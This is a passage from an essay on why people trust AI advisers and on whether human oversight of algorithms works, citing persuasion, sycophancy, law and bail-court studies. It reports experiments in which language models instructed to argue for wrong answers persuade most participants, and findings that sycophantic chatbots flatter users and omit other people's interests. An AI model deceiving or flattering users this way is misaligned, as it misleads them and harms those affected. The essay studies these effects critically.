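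The escape theory remains untested. The researchers used a single dilemma, didn't measure distress, and had no group that judged the case without advice. If advice works by relieving distress, it should have more effect when a question is more upsetting, but they didn't vary how upsetting the question was. The convict is also a problem for the theory. A recruiter torn between a friend and a stranger could have escaped the choice by following the convict's advice as easily as the algorithm's, but participants didn't follow it. A more ordinary explanation that fits both results is that people with no settled view treat a verdict from any source that seems competent as a little evidence, and a convict doesn't seem competent. *Justification optional*, a later version of the study, says only that advice "might" offer an easy escape.

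### Learning from an adviser's mistakes

People might learn to trust an unreliable machine less by using it, whatever made them trust it at first. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic, probability and general knowledge, each with two options and one right answer, and said how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each. The adviser was usually a language model told to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. The fifth chat was the test, and in it the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

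In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after every chat. They were then tested on a question they had been very unsure about. If the model had been right in all four earlier chats, 95 per cent of them adopted its answer. If it had been right in half, 80 per cent did. If it had been wrong every time, 61 per cent still did, even though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. With only two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because you can choose the other option, but most of these students didn't do so.

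The second experiment was the same except that nobody told the 128 students which answers were right. The model now persuaded 90 per cent of those it had always advised correctly, 88 per cent of those it had advised correctly half the time, and 89 per cent of those it had always advised incorrectly.

A small calculation shows what the missing feedback is worth. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that an adviser is good, and otherwise think it is poor. A good adviser errs once in ten answers and a poor one errs half the time. After you learn of four errors in a row, the probability that it is good should be

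(0.9 × 0.1⁴) / (0.9 × 0.1⁴ + 0.1 × 0.5⁴) ≈ 1.4 per cent.

If you never learn that they were errors, it should stay at 90. The students in the second experiment had been given very little to learn from, so they weren't necessarily foolish.

The third experiment made persuasion much harder. The test question was now the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 per cent on average), and the model argued for the wrong answer. Jones and colleagues also randomly chose which of the 420 students would get feedback.

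| | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The figures show how many people gave up their correct answer after a conversation. With feedback, they distinguished sharply between the two models. Without it, a model that had been wrong every time still talked nearly half of them out of something they had been almost certain of. (The gap between 38 and 48 per cent is small enough to be chance.)

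Some of the students had no conversation and saw only a message from "The LLM Assistant" that presented one answer as correct. The message persuaded 17 per cent of them, while conversations persuaded 42 per cent, which suggests that the main cause here was fluency rather than the machine heuristic. This seems to conflict with the trolley experiment, where adding an argument made no difference. Perhaps arguments matter more to people who start with a firm answer, or on a physics question, where a calculation can surprise them in a way that a paragraph about one life and five lives probably didn't.

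In the fourth experiment, everybody got feedback, and the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. Across all the chats, people ended up with the model's answer 83 per cent of the time and with the human's 65 per cent. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first chat, before it had any record, the figures were 83 per cent for the model and 50 for the human. In the test, the model persuaded 90 per cent after a perfect record and 55 per cent after a mixed one. For human advisers, the record made little difference, with 51 per cent persuaded after a perfect one and 45 after a mixed one. Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers couldn't explain even the right answers. One adviser argued that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". The experiment therefore again compared the model with weak human advisers.

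Trust in the models started high and fell only when people learned about mistakes, which matches what Dzindolet found with the photographs. People don't seem to wait for a machine to prove itself before they trust it.

In the first four chats of the third experiment, when the model disagreed with people who got no feedback, they adopted its answer 81 per cent of the time if it was true and only 48 per cent if it was false. So they could often tell that a claim was wrong, but they didn't conclude that the adviser was bad, and were as open to its next claim as anyone else. People who enjoy thinking hard were harder to persuade, but those who said they knew the subject were not.

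The models in these experiments had instructions to mislead, so 48 per cent is not an estimate of how often ordinary chatbots deceive people. Participants also earned nothing for being right, and all five chats took place in one session. The experiments show that people have little protection when an adviser is wrong, but they don't measure how often that happens.

### Why moral questions seldom supply feedback

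An experimenter can show the right answer on the screen after a question about helium. Nobody can do this for Ruth, who promised to sell her uncle her laptop before a colleague offered more for it. If a chatbot tells her to take the higher offer and she does, her uncle may say he doesn't mind, but he might just be polite. If he is hurt, she learns how her choice affected him, but not whether paying her rent justified hurting him. She also never finds out what would have happened if she had kept her word.

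Jones and colleagues list reasons why feedback is scarce even outside ethics. People mostly ask about things they don't know, so they can't recognise an error. Results come late, and many things besides the advice affect them. Some disputes never get a decisive answer. Moral questions usually have all these problems, and even complete knowledge of the consequences wouldn't settle how much each one matters.

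Jones and colleagues are unsure whether their results extend to ethics, where people can hold strong views that are part of their identity. Strong views should make people harder to sway, since confident participants were less easily swayed in all four experiments. But someone with a strong view about a promise has little reason to ask a chatbot. Those who do ask are more likely to resemble the students in the second experiment, who were unsure and got no feedback.

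Moral advice can be checked to some extent, but only if the person who receives it looks for feedback. Ruth can find out whether her uncle needed the laptop, ask again in different words, or wait to see whether she still agrees with the answer.

### Advisers that agree

Without an answer key, people may use their own opinion as one. Suppose again that Ruth is right about 70 per cent of moral questions. One adviser is right about 90 per cent, and its mistakes are independent of hers. It will agree with her when both are right or both are wrong, which happens

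0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66 per cent

of the time. A second adviser just repeats whatever she already thinks. It is right only 70 per cent of the time, but it agrees with her always. If she judges them by how often they give what seems to her the right answer, the worse adviser gets a perfect score and the better one gets 66 per cent.

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and reassure the user, can lead people to trust it more. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues compared people who got advice about a conflict with another person from a sycophantic model with people who got it from a less sycophantic one. Those who used the sycophantic model were less willing to try to repair the conflict. In two experiments, they also trusted the model more, rated its answers as better and said they were more likely to use it again.

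Cheng and colleagues examined the replies and found a possible reason for the first result. The sycophantic model's replies mentioned the other person less often and included less about that person's point of view. If Ruth complains that her uncle is making her feel guilty, she might read in reply that she is entitled to look after her finances. That is true, but it leaves out that he has been waiting three weeks for a computer.

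The word "dependence" in the study's title slightly overstates this evidence, since people who say they would use a chatbot again may still be able to manage without it. Warmth, as well as agreement, could make an answer seem better, because a warm reply is more pleasant to read. Still, it is worrying that trust went up while the advice got worse, at least from the other person's point of view.

Agreement seems to help persuaders too. In Jones and colleagues' chats, a model's odds of persuading the participant were about two and a half times as high when its first message contained flattery. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign the flattery.

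People sometimes prefer a chatbot that disagrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), Park, Varadarajan and colleagues measured the values of 121 people and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Three chatbots answered each dilemma. Participants most often wanted to ask the one that appealed to the values they ranked highest but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. They chose it 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 32 per cent for the chatbot that matched both their values and the choice those values seemed to favour.

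So some people, when they can compare advisers, like one that starts from what they care about and leads them to a new conclusion. But Park and colleagues inferred each person's preferred decision from a questionnaire. A father who values his family may already have wanted the promotion, in which case the "opposite" advice agreed with him. Participants also saw three answers side by side, whereas Ruth usually sees one, so she can't tell that it has left her uncle out.

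Familiarity may also increase trust. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Only some of the chatbots tailored their answers to the user. Repeated use did more than tailoring to change how competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it. Nobody checked the quality of its advice, so any rise in its perceived competence came without an independent test. But the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, and the researchers dropped anyone who missed a session, which may have excluded people who had lost patience with it.

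### Which causes track reliability?

A cause of trust tracks reliability if it would weaken when the machine got worse. The proposed causes differ greatly on this test.

| Cause of trust | What it responds to | Would it weaken if the machine got worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting few errors | Experience of other machines, then known errors | Yes, once people learn of the errors |
| Not checking | The aid's past record and the effort of checking | Slowly, because people who don't check miss the errors |
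| Fluency | How well the program writes | Only if its writing got worse too |
| Belief in objectivity | The fact that it is a machine | No |
| Distrust of people | What people think of the alternatives | No |
| Escape from a dilemma (unproven) | The user's distress | No |
| Agreement | The user's own opinion | No, and it can grow stronger |

The first two causes are mistakes that information can correct. A benefits office could audit a sample of its program's decisions and show the staff the errors, which would have the same effect on them as the screen had on the students in Jones and colleagues' study. The same method would work for the factual parts of a chatbot's advice.

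It would do much less for the moral parts, since an auditor would first have to decide what the right advice was. In those parts, little besides the causes in the lower half of the table affects trust. Fluency is a special case because it used to be better evidence than it is now. Badly informed people often reveal their ignorance when they speak, as the participant with the helium balloon did. In the fourth experiment, people succeeded 33 per cent of the time when arguing for false answers and 65 per cent when arguing for true ones. GPT-5 succeeded 63 per cent of the time with false answers and 78 per cent with true ones.

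People's tendency to trust a chatbot that agrees with them is the most troublesome cause of trust for a company that wants to improve its chatbot. If the company asks users to rate moral advice, or counts how many of them return, Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that the sycophantic version will score higher. The company would have to decide that other people affected by the advice, such as users' relatives, count as well, and find some way to ask them.

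## What do existing restrictions require, and does human oversight work?

Most laws that limit computers' judgement let the computer calculate or recommend, but require a person to make the decision or be available to change it. This requirement protects people only if that person can spot the computer's mistakes. A few laws bar computers from a role entirely, such as therapist. Neither kind of law usually covers a chatbot that gives moral advice to a private user, so its advice depends mostly on the company that built it.

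### Laws that require a human decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests.

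If the New Zealand mother whose payment may shrink on her son's 18th birthday lived in Germany, Article 22 would stop officials from automating that decision on their own initiative. It would still let the German parliament authorise the automation, as New Zealand's Parliament did, provided the law gave her some protection, such as a human review on request.

The word "solely" leaves a gap, since an office could have somebody click "approve" on whatever the program recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores estimating how likely people are to repay their debts. The court held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on it, even though the bank formally decides who gets a loan.

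The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a wider revision of the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among member states had dropped this change by March 2026. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on the wider revision. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the governments still have to negotiate the final law. The old text of Article 22 therefore remains in force.

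The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI that assesses entitlement to public benefits or helps judges interpret facts and law. *Article 14*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to reject the system's output or stop the system. Unusually for a law, the article also mentions automation bias, and developers must help overseers stay aware of it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras, two people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

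These duties do not apply yet. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records that governments approved a delay on 29 June 2026. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. Even then, a law like the Act would probably not cover New Zealand's birthday rule, because the Act isn't meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people. Article 22 of the older law makes no such distinction, so it would protect the mother better.

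Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act focuses on the companies that supply AI systems and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. An overseer with three minutes for each file may understand automation bias and still not have time to check the system's output.

China's Supreme People's Court set a firmer rule for judges in a December 2022 opinion on AI in the courts. However advanced the technology becomes, AI may not decide a case in place of a judge. Judges may use its output only as a reference and can stop using it at any time. But the same opinion encourages programs that flag rulings departing from the usual pattern in similar cases. A judge who expects questions about every departure may find it easier to follow the pattern, even without being ordered to.

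Under all these rules, people can still benefit from a program's calculations, so they lose less help than they would under a ban. But the rules take up staff time and let an official overrule a program that was right.

### Laws that bar a role

In August 2025 Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which restricts the use of AI in therapy. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork and, with the client's written consent, for support such as analysing recorded sessions. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions or communicate with clients therapeutically, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. Anyone who offers AI therapy without a licensed professional can be fined up to $10,000 per violation. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials.

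The law protects people from a program that names tall bridges to somebody who may be suicidal, and ensures that a client who receives bad therapy has a licensed person to complain about. But it makes no exception for programs that pass their trials, so it would also stop a company from selling a tested therapy program to people who have no therapist, the use for which the trial evidence is best. Weizenbaum would have approved, since he didn't think good results could justify machine therapists, but a legislator mainly worried about harm should want an exception for programs that pass.

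California regulates how companion chatbots behave instead of banning them. Since January 2026, companies that run them have needed a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also regularly remind users known to be children that they are talking to an AI. These rules cover chatbots not advertised as therapists, and lonely teenagers can still talk to one. But a company's chatbot can refer a teenager to a helpline and still give him terrible advice about his parents.

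### What companies tell their chatbots

If Ruth asks a chatbot whether she may break her promise to sell her laptop to her uncle, no official is making a decision about her and nobody is offering her therapy, so the company's own rules matter more. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, the models should be wary of promoting their own views and should encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. By default, they should not volunteer opinions on heated political issues such as abortion. They should also avoid moralising when nobody has asked, but should not give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy.

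In its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to be objective on contested questions and warns them against flattering users or always agreeing with them.

Both documents allow a chatbot to tell Ruth to keep her promise, because that is not a heated political issue. The restraint on political questions means that some users don't get a verdict they wanted, but it also stops one company's opinion on abortion from reaching a very large number of people at once, a danger no single human adviser poses.

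A company can change such rules when it likes, and its models may not follow them. In the donation experiment, ChatGPT affirmed most people's plans. This doesn't prove it broke the rule against sycophancy, because giving £20 of a prize to charity is a good plan. But people wouldn't have expected so much agreement from reading the rule.

### Can people catch the machine's mistakes?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and court rulings. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concluded that the evidence supports none of these approaches, because people can't reliably do what the policies require.

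Some of his evidence is about people who trust a program too much. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. Explaining how a program reached its answer doesn't reliably help, and in some studies it made people trust wrong answers more. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it.

Green also found a more troubling problem for anyone who wants computers to calculate and people to supply the values. In experiments with simulated cases, seeing a risk score led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. A judge who sees "high risk" at the top of a file may therefore think less about what prison would do to the defendant's children, even though the score doesn't measure that.

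Overseeing a good program can also be harder than doing its job. Suppose a program is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an official overrides it in ten. If she picks the ten at random, she will on average fix two errors and create eight, raising the total from 20 to 26. She breaks even only if the program was wrong in half the cases she picks, which is two and a half times its overall error rate. If the program is right in 95 cases, half is ten times its error rate.

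This makes it risky to judge oversight by how often people disagree with the program. Green notes that guidance from European and British regulators treats a process as solely automated if people agree with the program too often. An office that responds by encouraging more overrides will make more mistakes unless its staff can tell which decisions are wrong.

People can sometimes tell when a computer is wrong. Green mentions an evaluation which found that staff overrode many of the errors made by a program in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores reports of child abuse and neglect. People may also do well when a failure is extreme. Practical Ethics' *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?* describes two pricing programs that reacted to each other until a book about flies cost $23 million, an error almost anyone would have spotted. With errors that obvious, nearly all the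 overrides in the arithmetic above would be correct, which supports Kuflik's idea of letting people override a computer only in clearly identifiable emergencies.

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, the program that rates defendants' risk of reoffending, as long as the scores didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular, since a score that can't change any decision is useless. This is too harsh, because a score can affect the sentence in some close cases without determining it in most, as a character reference can. His stronger objection is that judges often don't notice how much such a score has affected them, so a judge's assurance that it made no difference is weak evidence.

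### Judges who override a bail program

The best field evidence comes from bail hearings in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. A program scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override its recommendation for any reason. They overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release, 54 per cent of recommendations to detain, and 18 per cent of all recommendations.

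Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the program at the same release rate. If a judge released 83 of 100 defendants, they asked how many of the 83 with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested. Comparing misconduct rates alone would be unfair to lenient judges, because a judge who releases nearly everyone will release more people who miss court or are arrested.

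The program would have released some people whom the judge kept in jail, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released almost everyone below a given risk score. The researchers used the trend across judges to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if a judge had released everyone below that score.

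They found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the program when they overrode it, and that nearly 70 per cent made overrides that were no better than random. On average, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the program. Since judges released 83 per cent of defendants, about 20 more people missed court or were arrested for every 1,000 defendants.

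The other 10 per cent of judges beat the program. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on the measures it used. Their advantage therefore probably came from information the program didn't use. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to race. The less accurate judges also detained more low-risk defendants after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The more accurate judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

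The researchers estimate that about one judge in ten beats the program, but most of their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show which ones do. A court would therefore struggle to let only the good judges override the program. It could still teach the others what the best ones look at, though nobody has shown that this would work.

These results are evidence that human oversight of predictions works poorly, but they are weaker evidence about moral judgement. By law, these judges had to consider only the risk of misconduct, and comparing them with a program makes sense only because that risk can be measured. A judge who passes sentence may also consider mercy, and later arrest records cannot show whether she was right to do so. The judges in the study also usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which seldom lasted five minutes. The study therefore tested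 how well people improve on a program when they read a file, not when they have a proper conversation with the defendant.

### Blame without control

Suppose a caseworker has to approve 140 of a computer program's decisions in a seven-hour day. She can reject any of them, but she has three minutes for each and reading a file properly takes ten, so she only has time to examine 42. If one of the other 98 wrongly stops a family's food benefits, she will still be on record as having approved it.

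The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the official absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the system and those who chose it.

Green describes a case in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The three companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief spoke of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and he and the companies had decided that detectives would work with it.

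The detective could have checked the match, so it is fair to hold him partly responsible. Green objects that human oversight lets the leaders praise the program when it works and blame the overseer when it fails. An overseer has real control only if she has the time and information to find a mistake, and can reject the output without suffering for it. An employer who hasn't provided these conditions should take most of the blame.

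A recommendation can also protect the person who follows it. In Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, bail judges received a program's recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright thinks they may have reduced judges' liability for mistakes. If a defendant commits a crime after release, the judge can point to the program. This presumably led nervous judges to release some people they would otherwise have jailed, though it sounds like an evasion of responsibility.

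Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, so public scrutiny made judges follow the algorithm more often without noticeably improving their decisions.

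In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) used money to test whether other people accept "the AI told me to" as an excuse. Decision-makers could either keep 100 points for themselves or take 60 and give 40 to a scheme that offsets carbon emissions. Some first read advice from a human or from GPT-4. Then 633 Americans learned what kind of advice a decision-maker had received and what the decision-maker had chosen. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point they spent took three from the decision-maker.

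When a selfish decision-maker had received no advice, people spent 5.41 points on average. The table shows how advice changed this.

| Advice before the selfish choice | From a human | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the points | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Share the points | 6.21 | 6.03 |

Following selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, and ignoring generous advice increased it. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no detectable difference to the punishment. People held the decision-maker mostly responsible in both cases, but they assigned slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one. When somebody had followed selfish advice, the average rating was 36 for an AI adviser and 38 for a human one, on a scale from 0 (the decision-maker is fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser is).

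This seems reasonable for someone who was free to share and gained by not sharing. But a clerk who follows her employer's program gains nothing from the decision and may get into trouble for refusing. Participants also had no way to punish the adviser or the company that made it, so the experiment can't show whether they would have preferred to.

### Hearing from the machine second

A program can also comment on a person's decision instead of proposing one. In the early 1980s Perry Miller, a physician and computer scientist at Yale, built ATTENDING, which criticised plans for anaesthesia. The anaesthetist typed in the patient's medical problems, the operation and a plan for putting the patient to sleep and keeping them asleep. The program then compared the risks of each step with those of the alternatives and printed a few paragraphs of comments.

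Suppose a patient with asthma needs an emergency operation soon after a meal. Putting him to sleep quickly lowers the risk that he will inhale food from his stomach, but inserting a breathing tube before he is deeply asleep can set off his asthma. Competent anaesthetists may weigh these dangers differently. A program that recommends a single answer hides this disagreement, whereas one that critiques the doctor's plan can accept either choice and point out the danger the doctor has considered less.

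The developers of ONCOCIN, the cancer program, also tried this approach. Doctors disliked having to correct its recommended treatment over small differences, so the developers changed the program to let doctors enter their own plan first. It then commented only where the difference mattered.

Having officials decide before they see the program's answer keeps the two judgements independent. Suppose an official is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, the program is right in 85, and their mistakes are unrelated. If both decide separately, they will disagree in 29 cases and make the same mistake in three. If a colleague then settles all 29 disagreements correctly, only those three errors will remain. If the official instead sees the program's answer first and always accepts it, there will be 15 errors and no disagreements to show which cases need checking. Real colleagues won't settle every disagreement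 correctly, but they will know which cases to review. Green lists asking people for a preliminary decision as one of the more promising ways to improve oversight.

Using the program as a critic saves no work, because the official still has to decide every case and then read the program's comments on it. A ministry that bought the program to cut costs therefore has little reason to use it this way.

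Visible corrections may also reduce trust in the professional. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan a university timetable with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser missed an invalid course and an AI caught the mistake. Everyone ended up with a correct timetable, but people had less trust in an adviser who had made a mistake, and didn't trust the AI more for correcting it. A doctor might therefore avoid a system that corrects her in front of patients. ATTENDING gave its comments to the anaesthetist, which seems better, provided somebody else reviews serious mistakes.

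Some offices require staff to give written reasons when they depart from a program's recommendation. Allegheny County also requires a supervisor's approval. These rules should discourage careless overrides, which would have helped in the bail court. But if staff have to explain only their disagreements, a tired caseworker has one more reason to agree. Requiring reasons for every decision that seriously harms someone, whether or not the program recommended it, would remove that incentive and give the person affected something specific to dispute.

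### Appeals and lessons from aviation

Like CCS Disability Action, Green thinks a right to human review is weak protection, since many people can't use it and those who can have already been harmed by the time they do. He also doubts that reviewers will correct the program well. That doubt seems too general, because an appeal can give the reviewer facts the program lacked. A mother can explain, for example, that she was in hospital when the letter came. The best bail judges also seem to have outperformed their program by using facts it didn't have.

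His point about delay is harder to answer. Aijaz (2026), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, similarly notes that in medicine and war there is often no time to contest a machine's decision. A benefits office does have time, and the ministry could keep paying the mother until someone reviews her case. That would cost money whenever the program was right, but the state can bear a few weeks of overpayment more easily than she can go a few weeks without money. Appeals still don't help people who never find out about a mistake, which is another reason to audit a sample of decisions.

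In *Automating medicine the ethical way*, Whitby (2015) looks to aviation for a better model. He argues that automation made flying safer and more efficient, but that this took more than building the technology and ordering professionals to use it. Aviation's experience suggests involving professionals fully in changes to procedures at every stage. The industry also negotiated who would be responsible for errors. By contrast, he thought the computer industry had rather low ethical standards and had never settled whether its engineers are responsible for human errors that a badly designed screen helps to cause.

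For the caseworker with 140 files, this would mean helping to decide, with her colleagues, how many files one person can review and who is responsible for an error that nobody had time to find. The advice is good, but a benefits office lacks two of aviation's advantages. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, and a crash is hard to overlook. If a program wrongly rejects a claim, the staff lose nothing and may never hear about it.

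Green would put the main check before anyone uses the program. An agency would have to explain in writing why the program suits the decision, show evidence that any planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval. This places responsibility on the people who choose the program, and an agency couldn't meet these requirements just by adding an "approve" button. It also gives the public a say in questions such as how bad it is to miss an abused child, which an overseer can't settle by reviewing individual cases.

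The proposal sets a stricter standard for programs than for the people they would replace. A child-protection office would need evidence to introduce a risk score, but not to keep relying on social workers, who might be missing more cases than the score would. It would be fairer to test both on the same files and compare their mistakes before the public decides.
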